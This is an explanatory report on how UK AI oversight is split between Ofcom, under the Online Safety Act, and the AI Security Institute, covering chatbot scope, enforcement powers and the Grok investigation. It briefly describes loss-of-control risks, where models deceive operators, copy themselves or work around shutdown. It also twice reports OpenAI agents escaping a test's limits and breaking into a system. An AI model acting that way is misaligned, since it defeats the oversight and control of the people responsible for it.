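# Ofcom and the AI Security Institute: how the UK divides AI oversight

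## What are Ofcom and the AI Security Institute?

Ofcom (the Office of Communications) is the United Kingdom's regulator for telecoms, broadcasting, post and online safety. The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the UK government that tests the most capable AI models and studies the risks they pose. Both bodies deal with harm from AI. Ofcom has legal power over companies that run certain online services, some of which contain AI. The Institute cannot compel companies to do anything, and it tests models mostly with the agreement of the companies that build them.

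### A regulator and a research body

Ofcom is a statutory regulator, a public body created and given its powers by Acts of Parliament. Such Acts set out companies' duties to the public in a particular field and give the regulator powers to enforce them. The main ones for Ofcom are the Communications Act 2003 and the Online Safety Act 2023. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, is a research body inside government. Ministers set up such bodies to learn about a subject, and can rename, move or close them without a vote in Parliament. The Institute dates from November 2023, and ministers have since renamed it once and moved it once, both without an Act.

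Ofcom also works at some distance from ministers, as the process for making its codes of practice shows. A code sets out measures that companies can take to meet their legal duties. Ofcom writes the code and submits it to a minister, who lays it before Parliament. If neither House objects within 40 days, Ofcom may issue the code, which takes effect 21 days later. In *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, the online safety minister, Ian Murray (2026), started the 40-day period on 16 November for amendments to four codes and for one new code, and described Ofcom as "the independent regulator".

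This independence does not stop ministers from pressing Ofcom to act. As technology secretary, Liz Kendall (2025) wrote to Ofcom's chief executive in *Implementation and enforcement of the Online Safety Act* that it was "imperative" to implement the whole Act as quickly as possible. Ofcom must also show the Secretary of State what it plans to publish at least 24 hours ahead, under a duty that Parliament added to the Communications Act in 2017. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport* (2020) describes this arrangement, which does not give ministers a veto.

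The Institute is part of a government department, so it lacks Ofcom's independence from ministers. Its founders wanted it to be independent of industry. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from what was then the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, argued for outside tests free of commercial pressure, because companies were running most evaluations of the most advanced systems themselves and nobody outside could verify the results. The department added that tests touching on national security need very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. That is a decent argument for having a state laboratory, but it does not settle whether the laboratory should have legal powers. The department was clear at the time that the Institute would not have them.

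Regulated companies pay fees towards Ofcom's costs, while taxpayers fund the Institute. The government's report on ministers' functions under the *Communications Act 2003* records that the technology secretary laid, on Ofcom's behalf, the June 2025 regulations about the information that online services must submit for these fees.

When something goes wrong, different people answer to Parliament for Ofcom and for AI safety. Ofcom's chair and chief executive answer for their own decisions, as they did before MPs on 20 October 2026 (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026). On AI safety, MPs question the minister. After OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test in July 2026, the Commons science committee sent its questions to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in a letter of 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026; ARIA is a separate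 agency that funds research).

The largest difference is that Ofcom can compel companies to act and the Institute cannot. A company that breaks the Online Safety Act risks a fine of up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, or having its service blocked in the UK, according to the government warning in Nation.Cymru's *Ofcom to report social media firms that fail to protect women*. A company that refuses to cooperate with the Institute breaks no law. The AI security measures that ministers announced in October 2026 did not change this. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the package contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

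### Ofcom's remit, before and after the Online Safety Act

For most of its history, Ofcom regulated competition in telecoms and standards in broadcasting, and the companies it oversaw knew what to expect. Sir Ian Cheshire, who became chair in 2026, had experienced this oversight at the telecoms company BT and at Channel 4, and he described it to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee as a practised form of regulation. He called today's Ofcom a "multiregulator", with separate remits that need different kinds of staff, and said that online safety had transformed it within three years. In his view, nobody had tried to regulate online safety in this way before.

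The Online Safety Act mainly covers user-to-user services, such as social networks, where one person can come across what another has posted, and search services, which let people search more than one website or database. Providers of either kind must assess the risks on their service and then put proportionate systems in place to protect users. Ofcom judges whether those systems are good enough, but does not rule on individual posts.

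For example, the November 2026 package includes hash matching, in which software compares content on a service with a database of known illegal material so that the company can find and remove copies before they spread. Ofcom recommends hash matching for known images of child sexual abuse and for terrorist material. It recommends other detection technology for abuse images that are not yet in any database. Murray told Parliament that Ofcom also plans to consult in spring 2027 on using such technology against a wider range of harms.

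Cheshire told MPs that Ofcom's staff had spent a year and a half on codes and had produced about nine major pieces. He knew this could look like inactivity from outside, but argued that without a code Ofcom has nothing to measure a company's conduct against, and so can't enforce the Act. That defence is reasonable, though it also means that the Act took practical effect well after it was passed. Cheshire said Ofcom was only now starting the compliance phase.

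AI comes under this remit through the services that the Act regulates, so the Act covers some chatbots and not others. In *PM: "No platform gets a free pass"* (2026), the government promised to close this gap for illegal content. The best-known case so far is Grok, a chatbot inside the social network X. People used it widely to make fake nude images of women. Cheshire cited the case to MPs as an example of how hard it can be to establish the facts, saying that Ofcom did not know what Grok had done until it was inside the investigation.

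### Frontier AI and evaluation

The Institute starts from the model, the trained system that a chatbot or any other AI product runs on. It focuses mainly on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write code, answer chemistry questions and draft a letter, unlike one that only reads X-rays. The frontier moves as models improve, so the model behind the first ChatGPT was close to it in 2022 but is now far behind. In 2023 DSIT assigned the Institute to study the most advanced current capabilities and whatever came next, in both open-source systems and those that companies keep behind access controls.

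An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. A tester might set a model loose on a mock computer network and record how far it breaks in, or try a long series of tricks to get a forbidden answer out of it. The founding paper had four areas in view:

- dual-use capabilities, which means skills that could help an attacker, for instance with cybercrime or with chemical and biological weapons
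- effects on society, such as manipulation, biased outputs and damage to democracy
- the strength of a system's own safeguards and security
- loss of control, where a model deceives its operators, copies itself or works around attempts to stop it

The department acknowledged that evaluations may miss the full extent of what a model can do and may fail to show that a safeguard works. The Institute was therefore never to certify any system as "safe", and it would not be responsible for decisions to release one. Its results were to serve as an early warning for governments and companies, who would then decide for themselves. The department also made the Institute responsible for basic research on AI safety and for passing information, on a voluntary basis, between companies, governments, researchers and the public.

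### From taskforce to Security Institute

The Institute grew out of a smaller team, the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had worked in government since April 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). "Foundation model" is another term for a large general-purpose model. The team soon became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November 2023, around the time of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government turned it into the AI Safety Institute. According to its founding paper, the Institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation", and this is still true.

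Under the Labour government that followed, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. (The OECD's entry mistakenly gives January.) Ten days later he explained why in a statement to both Houses, published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The Institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would gain a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. Its work did not "centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination".

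People disagree about how much the renaming changed. Kyle said the new name only reflected what the staff had always done, and TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* quotes him as saying that the work "won't change". GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reports that commenters on the Institute's LinkedIn page objected that security is a narrower idea than safety. But the OECD describes the change as broadening the Institute's scope to include cyber threats.

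The founding paper already listed cybercrime and weapons in 2023, so the broadening described by the OECD is hard to find, apart from the new team on crime. But the paper also listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination, which ministers later dropped, and that does not fit Kyle's claim of unbroken continuity. The dropped work was a portion of one area out of four, and the rest carried on. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute's *About* page still listed loss of control and the use of AI to influence what people think among its research topics.

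### Where each body sits since July 2026

Until the summer of 2026, both bodies came under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The Institute was part of DSIT, and DSIT was Ofcom's sponsor, meaning it looked after Ofcom's relations with government. Parallel Parliament's *Ofcom* (2025) reproduces a June 2025 answer in which a culture minister confirmed DSIT's sponsorship and added that her own department kept broadcasting policy. From September 2025, Narayan was the junior minister for both AI and online safety, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*.

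Andy Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026 and in his first week abolished DSIT, which Sunak had created three years earlier. The official reason was that technology is the foundation of every sector and should not have its own department. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (James Ball, 2026) reports that many experts rated DSIT highly, but one former Institute for Government programme director complained of low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress on policy.

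*Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, announced the Institute's move to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, together with AI strategy and the use of AI in public services. The government's page on the *AI Security Institute* now places it there. Narayan is responsible for it as Minister for Artificial Intelligence, a post shared between the Cabinet Office and the business department. He attends Cabinet but is not a full member. His official biography, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, lists the Institute in his Cabinet Office portfolio and general "AI policy" in his business one. The centre of government also has a new AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, described in *AI to power change at the heart of government*. It is unrelated to the 2023 taskforce, despite the similar name.

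The fact sheet does not name Ofcom, but its sponsor is now almost certainly the enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), whose Secretary of State, Lisa Nandy, would then answer for Ofcom's field in Cabinet. DCMS took on telecoms, media and online safety, which are most of the fields that Ofcom regulates. Nandy made the government's statement on protecting children online in September, which is in Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), and Murray, her minister for online safety, laid Ofcom's codes in November.

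One Secretary of State used to oversee both Ofcom and the Institute, but now nobody below the Prime Minister does. The departments can still work together. DCMS and the Institute both signed the October announcement, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). But when an AI product raises one question about the service and another about the underlying model, two departments now have to provide the answers.

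| | Ofcom | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | Acts of Parliament, chiefly the Communications Act 2003 and the Online Safety Act 2023 | No Act of its own; ministers created it by policy decision |
| **Object of scrutiny** | For online safety, services and the systems their providers use to protect users | AI models, their capabilities and their safeguards |
| **Moment of intervention** | Mainly while a service is open to UK users | Before a model's release where the developer gives access, and afterwards |
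| **Sanctions** | Fines of up to 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue; blocking of a service in the UK | None |

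## Which AI services does the Online Safety Act cover?

The Online Safety Act covers only some chatbots, although it is often described as covering all of them. It has no category for chatbots. It places duties on three kinds of internet service, and a chatbot comes under the Act only if it is one of these services or part of one. In a written answer in June 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026), Kanishka Narayan accurately said that the Act requires "some AI chatbots" to protect their users.

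### The legal tests

Under section 3 of the Online Safety Act 2023, a user-to-user service is an internet service on which content that one user generates, uploads or shares "may be encountered by another user". A service qualifies if it has a function that allows this, even if no other user ever encounters the content. Whether a chatbot qualifies therefore depends on what users can do with its output, regardless of how capable the underlying model is.

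The same section of the Online Safety Act defines a search service as an internet service that is or includes a search engine. A regulated user-to-user service that includes a public search engine is a "combined service", and its provider has the duties for both types of service.

The third category is services whose providers publish pornography. Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services* confirms that a service in several categories must meet the requirements of each. Providers of user-to-user and search services must tackle illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, protect them from some legal material, such as posts that encourage suicide or eating disorders. Pornography providers must use "highly effective" age checks to keep children out. A standalone chatbot that can generate pornographic images therefore comes under the Act, but its provider may have to do little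 more than check users' ages.

The House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026) dates the illegal content duties to March 2025 and the age checks to the end of July 2025.

### Ofcom's letter and its later explainer

Ofcom explained how these tests apply to generative AI in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots*, published on 8 November 2024, before the main duties had begun. In it, Lindsey Fussell, then Ofcom's interim head of online safety, described the incidents that had prompted the letter. An American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. A week before the letter, Ofcom learned that users of a chatbot platform had created "virtual clones" of real people and of dead children, including Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British teenagers whose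 deaths had been national news.

Fussell first reasoned that a site is a user-to-user service if it lets users share its chatbot's output with other users. A group chat with a bot in it is enough. The same goes for an app on which people build their own chatbots and offer them to others. Whatever those chatbots produce counts as user-generated content, the material that a user-to-user provider has to deal with. AI output that somebody posts on a social network also counts, wherever they made it. Ofcom's example was deepfake fraud, which the law treats the same way as fraud written by a person.

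Ofcom's letter also classes a tool that brings in live results from several websites as a search service, even if it has no connection to a traditional search engine. Ofcom gave the example of a user who asks a health question and receives an answer drawn from medical advice sites and patient forums. The Act also covers tools that can generate pornographic material, but the relevant duties apply only to images, video and audio, so they seem not to apply to a companion app that produces only sexual text.

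All of this was an interpretation of the existing Act, which only Parliament, or ministers using powers that Parliament gives them, can widen. Ofcom also listed the products that were in scope but not those that were out. In April 2025 Andy Burrows, who runs the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity, called Ofcom's response to chatbots "muddled and confused". According to The Star's *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns* (2025), he complained that the regulator had repeatedly declined to say whether chatbots could trigger the illegal content duties at all. The complaint was a little harsh, because the letter had answered the question for several kinds of product, but it was fair about the rest. MLex, a regulatory news service, reports that Mark Bunting of Ofcom admitted that chatbots such as ChatGPT occupy a grey area and that the regulator takes them case by case.

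Ofcom finally described the gap on 18 December 2025. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot is outside the Act if it meets three conditions:

- it lets people interact only with the chatbot and with no other users
- it does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers
- it cannot generate pornographic content

A chatbot has to meet all three conditions to fall outside the Act. Ofcom was less careful in a news release about its research on AI companions, published on 24 November 2026. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* linked the first two conditions with "or" and left out the third, as though a chatbot without web search were automatically exempt. The December wording is the one that fits the Act, since a chatbot that never searches anything can still be a user-to-user service.

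### Six cases

The first case is a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok on X. The network is already a user-to-user service, which is why Ofcom could open an investigation into X. If a user has the chatbot make an image and then posts it, the image is that user's content. Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026) traces this to section 55, which includes material that a user generates with an automated tool. The law firm is much less sure about replies from a chatbot that the network itself controls. A user-to-user provider has to act only on user-generated content, which excludes the output of the provider's own accounts. The chatbot may therefore belong in the network's risk assessment even if some of its replies trigger no duty.

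Ofcom took a similar position in its update on Grok. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) quotes Ofcom as saying that images a chatbot makes without searching the internet "are not generally in scope". A briefing on Mondaq, which carries law firms' articles, says the exceptions are pornography and images that users can share with other users of the chatbot.

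An app where users publish chatbot characters is easier to classify. Even if each conversation is private, the character's words are user-generated content because one user made the character and another is talking to it. Winston Taylor puts Girlfriend GPT, whose users can share characters, in this category.

Even here, the duties on illegal content are hard to apply to a language model's output, because it is hard to say whose intent lies behind it. Content is illegal under the Act only if there are reasonable grounds to infer an offence, and most serious offences require a state of mind, such as intent. Under section 59(12), content from a bot can still amount to an offence. Winston Taylor reads this as settling only the conduct part of the crime and leaving the mental part open. The firm thinks intent is easier to attribute where a chatbot follows fixed rules than where an AI model responds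 unpredictably. If nobody can infer an offence, the provider has no illegal content to remove. The children's duties avoid this difficulty because they depend on what the content does to a child, not on who or what wrote it.

The provider of an assistant that searches the web may have wider duties than a social network has for its own chatbot. The Act defines search results as whatever the search engine's operation presents in response to a request, so a summary written by the model could count. But many assistants send their queries to another company's search engine, and Winston Taylor asks whether the company behind such an assistant controls the search function enough to be its provider. It is also unclear how much of a product counts as a search service when it answers some questions from the web and others from what the model learned in training. Until Ofcom or a court decides a case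 on these questions, companies must judge for themselves.

A standalone chatbot without search is outside the Act if it cannot generate pornography. Winston Taylor gives the example of Replika, which lets a user talk to an AI girlfriend and nobody else. The firm compares it to a game in which players never meet one another. This result is odd given what prompted Ofcom's letter. A person can become as attached to a private companion as to one from a public library of characters, but only the provider of the public library has duties under the Act. A company could also bring its chatbot under the Act by adding a group chat, or take it out by removing one, without changing the model.

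The gap may be smaller than it sounds. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in *Growing up in the online world* (2026) that the majority of the chatbots children use most are already in scope. It did not name them, and counting popular chatbots is little help in judging the risk from smaller companion apps.

Neither Ofcom document deals with a developer that sells other businesses access to its model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers. On the tests as they stand, the duties fall on whoever provides the service that people use. If a start-up builds a character app on someone else's model, the start-up has to carry out the risk assessment. Section 226 of the Online Safety Act supports this reading. For some of the rules on who counts as a provider, it treats whoever makes a generating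 tool available on a service as controlling what the tool generates. The model's developer would come under the Act only if its own product met one of the tests, for instance by offering web search. This division is awkward because usually only the developer can retrain the model.

Last, Ofcom will have no say over a model that its developer uses only internally, to write code or run experiments, however capable the model is. No outside user sees its output, so it is neither a public chatbot nor a search product. The Act also distinguishes public services from internal ones. Section 4, for example, does not count a search engine as public if it meets the conditions for an internal business service.

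### The power in the Crime and Policing Act

On 16 February 2026 the Prime Minister, then Keir Starmer, promised to close the gap. The headline commitment in *PM* was to "force all AI chatbot providers to abide by illegal content duties". The notes at the end described a more modest step, an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would allow the government to require this of chatbots then outside the Act.

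The amendment became law when the Bill received Royal Assent, which the law firm Osborne Clarke dates to 29 April 2026. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* took effect immediately and adds a new section 216A to the Online Safety Act. The new section lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act by regulations, which both Houses must approve, to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences". The Online Safety Act's list of these offences includes terrorism, child sexual abuse and certain drugs and weapons offences. The new section does not itself place a duty on any chatbot company.

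The power is very broad within those limits. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, however small a part of the service that content is. It does not matter whether users can meet each other or whether the product searches the web, so the distinctions in Ofcom's explainer would lose most of their importance. Regulations could give providers of AI services the illegal content duties that social networks and search engines already have. They could also:

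- require providers to report AI-generated child sexual abuse material
- extend the rules on fraudulent advertising to them
- charge them fees towards Ofcom's costs
- give Ofcom its usual powers over them to demand information, impose fines and write codes of practice
- apply the rules to services based abroad that have links with the UK

Ministers could even rewrite section 59(12), the provision on bots, to address the problem of intent. In *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, Stephenson Harwood expects regulations to cover a significantly wider range of chatbots. However, ministers can exempt particular kinds of service, so the regulations may not cover every chatbot.

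No such regulations appear to exist as of early December 2026, even in draft. Section 249 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires the Secretary of State to report to Parliament on progress by 31 December, unless a draft comes first. The government promised in July to act "swiftly", but in its November release Ofcom still described the illegal content duties for chatbot providers as something the government "plans to introduce". The duties have no start date, and they may take time to have an effect once they begin if Ofcom has to write a new code first.

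Starmer's government argued that legislating in this way would let ministers respond to new technology within months, whereas a new Act might take years. But seven months after Royal Assent, the companies outside the Act still have no new duties. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026) criticises the "seemingly constant and often rushed moving of the goalposts" across online safety law. Chatbot makers face a milder version of this problem, since ministers have announced that the rules will change but not how.

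### Powers over children's access

A second Act gives ministers a different way to regulate chatbots. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act also received Royal Assent on 29 April, according to DLA Piper's *Online Safety Act* (2026). Section 70 of the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State require providers to keep children below a chosen age off particular internet services or features, or to restrict their access, for example by limiting their time there. This power can cover a standalone companion chatbot because it is not limited to user-to-user or search services. It can also apply where the content is legal, since the test is a risk of harm to children. Ofcom must provide research or advice if the minister asks, and regulations can make the requirements enforceable under Ofcom's existing powers.

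The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology plans to bar under-18s from chatbot services that mainly offer sexualised content and to require other chatbots to switch off sexual role-play for them. All chatbots in scope will have to build in regular breaks for children, and the government will decide the length and frequency after taking expert advice. Ministers may ban children from some chatbots that give harmful mental health advice if other measures fail. The plans exempt chatbots that businesses typically use, including those for customer service, and leave the exact definitions to regulations.

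The timetable for the chatbot rules is also uncertain, because section 71 sets a deadline only for the first regulations. Ministers must lay those before Parliament within a year of their progress statement, which they published on 15 June 2026. The first regulations are to be those that ban under-16s from social media, which the government intends to lay by the end of 2026 and bring into force in spring 2027. Laying them will meet the statutory deadline of mid-June 2027. The timing of the chatbot rules will then depend on the government's promise in July to bring further regulations within a year. In November, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that ministers were still considering further options for chatbots, including a ban on those that seriously threaten children.

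### What the wider scope would leave out

The table shows how the Act treats the six cases now and how it could treat them if ministers made full use of section 216A. The right-hand column is an interpretation of that power, because there are no regulations under it.

| AI product | Under the Act now | With the fullest use of section 216A |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot in a social network** | The network is covered; the chatbot's own replies may not be | Duties could extend to the replies |
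| **App with user-made characters** | Covered | Covered; ministers could clarify the question of intent |
| **Assistant that searches the web** | Covered in Ofcom's view, with unclear boundaries | Covered with or without search |
| **Standalone chatbot without search** | Not covered unless it can generate pornography | Covered |
| **Model sold through an API** | The customer's service may be covered; the developer usually is not | The developer could be covered, depending on definitions and exemptions |
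| **Model used only inside its developer** | Not covered | Almost certainly not covered |

Legal but harmful output is the most obvious omission for ordinary users. A standalone chatbot that gives an adult bad medical advice, or encourages an unhealthy dependence, may produce no illegal content and involve no priority offence. The children's power can deal with some of this for under-18s. Adults would have to rely on other law, such as the medical device rules, which cover chatbots that claim to diagnose or treat a mental health condition.

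Dangerous capabilities are a harder case, because regulations could overlap with the AI Security Institute's work on weapons. A chatbot that helped a user prepare a terrorist attack would be facilitating a priority offence, so regulations could require its provider to assess and reduce that risk. But the duties would concern illegal content and offences on a service, while the Institute studies what a model can do, whether or not anyone has asked it to. A provider could adequately assess illegal content without finding out whether its model can break into a computer network unaided. Section 216A does not mention tests for such capabilities or include a procedure for approving or delaying a model's release. Its stated purpose is to reduce harm to individuals in the UK, and it gives ministers no power to change the Act's definition of harm.

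The same Crime and Policing Act contains one rule about models themselves. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on child sexual abuse material, describes a new criminal offence covering AI models that someone has optimised to create such material. The offence can apply to a model before any service distributes its output. However, it covers only this narrow category and gives Ofcom no general role in checking models.

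The largest gap in the Act's coverage is conduct before a model's release. A developer that is still training or testing a model may have no public service for Ofcom to regulate, but the model can still do damage, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped the limits of a test in July 2026. Section 216A covers "the use of AI services" for priority offences, which fits a criminal using a chatbot much better than an agent that breaks into a system on its own during an experiment. Even if ministers made every regulation the section permits, a developer could train such a model and run it internally without owing Ofcom a risk assessment.

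## What can Ofcom make an AI company do?

If an AI company runs a service that the Online Safety Act covers, Ofcom can demand its records, watch its systems at work, order it to fix faults and fine it. In the worst cases, Ofcom can ask a court to block UK users' access to the service. It often prefers milder measures. Its best-known AI case, the investigation of X over the chatbot Grok, began in January 2026 and has not yet reached a provisional decision.

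### Risk assessments

A company has duties under the Act before Ofcom takes any interest in it. Section 9 requires the provider of a user-to-user service to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk that people will come across illegal content there. Section 10 then requires the provider to take proportionate measures against that content. For the most serious kinds, which include child sexual abuse material and intimate image abuse, the provider must try to prevent people from encountering the material and quickly take down any that appears. Sections 11 and 12 set similar duties for content that harms children, and sections 26 to 29 set the equivalent duties for search services.

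Providers must complete the assessment but need not submit it unless Ofcom formally asks, as Ofcom explained in a freedom of information response, *Enforcement action against X Twitter under the Online Safety Act*. In 2025 Ofcom reviewed 104 assessments, totalling more than 10,000 pages. It told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns, and all 11 sent revised versions or further information.

Snapchat gave Ofcom the most trouble of the 11. Ofcom thought the company had understated how likely illegal content was on the app, and still thought so after a first revision. It then warned Snapchat that it was considering enforcement action and put it through "compliance remediation", a last chance to comply before a formal case. Snapchat reassessed every harm and raised its risk ratings, which obliges it to adopt a broader set of safety measures. These assessments matter because a company that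 rates its own chatbot as low-risk has fewer safety measures to adopt.

Providers must also update their risk assessment before they make a significant change to a service. According to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq (2026), Ofcom has been examining whether X did this before it introduced or modified Grok. On 6 October 2026, Ofcom opened a case against Meta over whether it adequately assessed the risks of Instagram Instants before launching it. This duty is the nearest thing in the Act to a safety check before release, but the company carries out the check itself and does not need anyone's permission to go ahead.

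### Getting the evidence

Ofcom's main tool for finding out what a company has done is the information notice, a legally binding demand under section 100. Ofcom can use one to monitor a company it does not suspect of anything. The company may have to generate new information as well as hand over existing documents. Section 100 also lets Ofcom view a service's systems and algorithms remotely as they run, or view the results of a test it has specified. For a chatbot, Ofcom could presumably draw up a list of prompts, have the company run them and see which ones the filters block. Ofcom has not mentioned such a test in its published accounts of its AI cases.

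Ofcom can also send a notice to people who do not provide the service but seem to have relevant information. The company that runs a chatbot has often bought the model from somebody else, so Ofcom could ask the developer how the model's safeguards work, even if it had no case against the developer.

Section 102(8) requires the recipient to comply, and Ofcom regularly fines companies that don't. In May 2026 it fined Youngtek Solutions, a pornography provider, £100,000 for responding after the deadline. In July it fined the provider of fapello.com only £30,000 for not responding at all. Fines this small would not worry a large AI developer, but some failures to respond are also crimes under the Act.

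Ofcom has stronger ways to gather evidence if documents are not enough:

- Under section 104 it can have a "skilled person", an outside expert, report on a possible breach or on the risk of one, at the provider's expense.
- Under section 106 it can require a provider's managers and staff to attend an interview once it has opened an investigation.
- Section 107 and Schedule 12 let it enter and inspect business premises, and make a provider submit to an audit.

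An expert's report looks the most useful of these for an AI company, because a specialist could spend several weeks testing a filter, while an interviewer could only ask about it. Audits seem to be at an early stage. CARE's *Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety* (2026), from a Christian campaign group, said in May that Ofcom was still exploring independent audits to verify what platforms tell it.

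Ofcom can also learn a good deal without these powers by using a product as a customer would. Its *Transparency notice* (June 2026) announced that its researchers would set up fictional accounts for children aged 13 to 17 on social media and video services and record what the services showed them. Ofcom was also researching AI chatbots. Such work can show that a safeguard fails, but not whether the company knew about the failure.

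### Decisions and fines

When Ofcom has reasonable grounds to think that a provider has broken the rules, it issues a provisional notice of contravention under section 130. The notice sets out the evidence, and the company can reply before Ofcom decides. Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd’s compliance* shows that AVS Group, which ran 18 pornography sites, had 20 working days to reply. The message board 4chan had 10, according to Biometric Update's *Ofcom fines Kick, threatens 4chan as OSA enforcement steadily dials up*. Ofcom's *Online safety enforcement guidance* also sets out a settlement procedure for companies that would rather not contest the case.

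In its final decision, which the Act calls a confirmation decision (section 132), Ofcom can order the company to take particular steps, fine it, or both. In December 2025 Ofcom fined AVS £1 million for inadequate age checks and gave it 72 hours to install effective ones, with a penalty of £1,000 for each day it was late. Ofcom fined the company another £50,000 for ignoring information requests.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For a company with revenue of £40 billion, the maximum is £4 billion. For companies with revenue below £180 million, the maximum is £18 million, which is 18% of revenue for a chatbot company with revenue of £100 million and more than three years' revenue for a start-up with revenue of £5 million. Ofcom must keep each fine proportionate, so it is unlikely to fine a start-up that much. These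 figures assume that all the revenue is "qualifying", which may not be true for a developer that earns much of its money outside the regulated service.

Actual fines have been far lower. In five cases between December 2025 and September 2026, Ofcom fined pornography providers between £500,000 and £1 million each for missing or inadequate age checks. Ofcom (2026) announced the latest on 4 September, a fine of £700,000 plus £30,000 for failing to answer an information request. Companies do not always pay on time. AVS missed the deadline for its main fines, and in such cases Ofcom has to pursue the debt.

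### Criminal liability and court orders

Ofcom's powers over individuals mostly concern information. If a chatbot produces something terrible, a chief executive risks prosecution for how the company then treats Ofcom, rather than for the output itself. Under section 109 it is a crime to ignore an information notice, knowingly give Ofcom false answers, or destroy what it has asked for. Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for its answers (section 103), and that manager commits an offence under section 110 by failing to take all reasonable steps to prevent the company's offence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Section 138 creates a separate offence of disobeying a final decision's orders on children's safety or child sexual abuse material.

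As a last resort, Ofcom can ask a court for orders it calls "business disruption measures", which it reserves for the most serious continuing breaches. Under section 144, the court can require other businesses, such as payment companies and advertisers, to stop serving the site. Under section 146, it can make internet providers block access from the UK. It can also make interim versions of both orders in urgent cases. The court must be satisfied that an order is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the UK.

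A blocking order would suit a company that has no staff or assets in Britain and ignores fines. It would be a much bigger step against an assistant that millions of people use at work, because it would stop harmless uses along with illegal ones. The threat may therefore be less believable against a large AI company than against a pornography site.

### The investigation of X over Grok

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 about reports that people were using Grok to undress images of women and to sexualise images of children. It gave the company until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. X replied in time, according to Advanced Television's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, one week after its first contact.

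Ofcom is investigating X Internet Unlimited Company, which provides the social network. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the initial scope as duties under sections 9 to 12, on risk assessment and safety, and sections 20 to 22, on reporting, complaints, and users' privacy and freedom of expression. Ofcom asked whether X had properly assessed the risk of illegal content, whether users could easily report it, and how X's moderators had dealt with the reports, but not whether Grok was a safe model.

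Grok's developer was then a separate company, xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI. According to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom determined on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation. Ofcom could therefore examine the network where the images spread but not the company that had trained the model.

| Date in 2026 | Stage of the case | Days since opening |
|---|---|---|
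| **12 January** | Ofcom opens the investigation | 0 |
| **3 February** | Ofcom says that xAI is outside its jurisdiction in this case | 22 |
| **14 October** | Ofcom narrows the case to illegal content, reporting and complaints | 275 |
| **2 December** | The case is still open, with no provisional decision | 324 |

In October Ofcom dropped the children's duties from the case for now, without making findings. While reviewing X's evidence, it had found that accounts without a verified adult age could sometimes still reach pornography that X had placed behind an age gate. X fixed this when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom acknowledged that the fault arose only under specific conditions and was not directly related to the reports about Grok. One advantage of a formal investigation is that it can find problems nobody had complained about. But this one took nine months to reach this stage, and Ofcom had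 still not decided the question that caused the public outcry.

X had also restricted its Grok account earlier in the year to stop it from creating intimate images of real people. It is unclear how well this worked. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* notes that Reuters had found Grok still producing sexualised images when prompted, even after users said the people shown had not consented.

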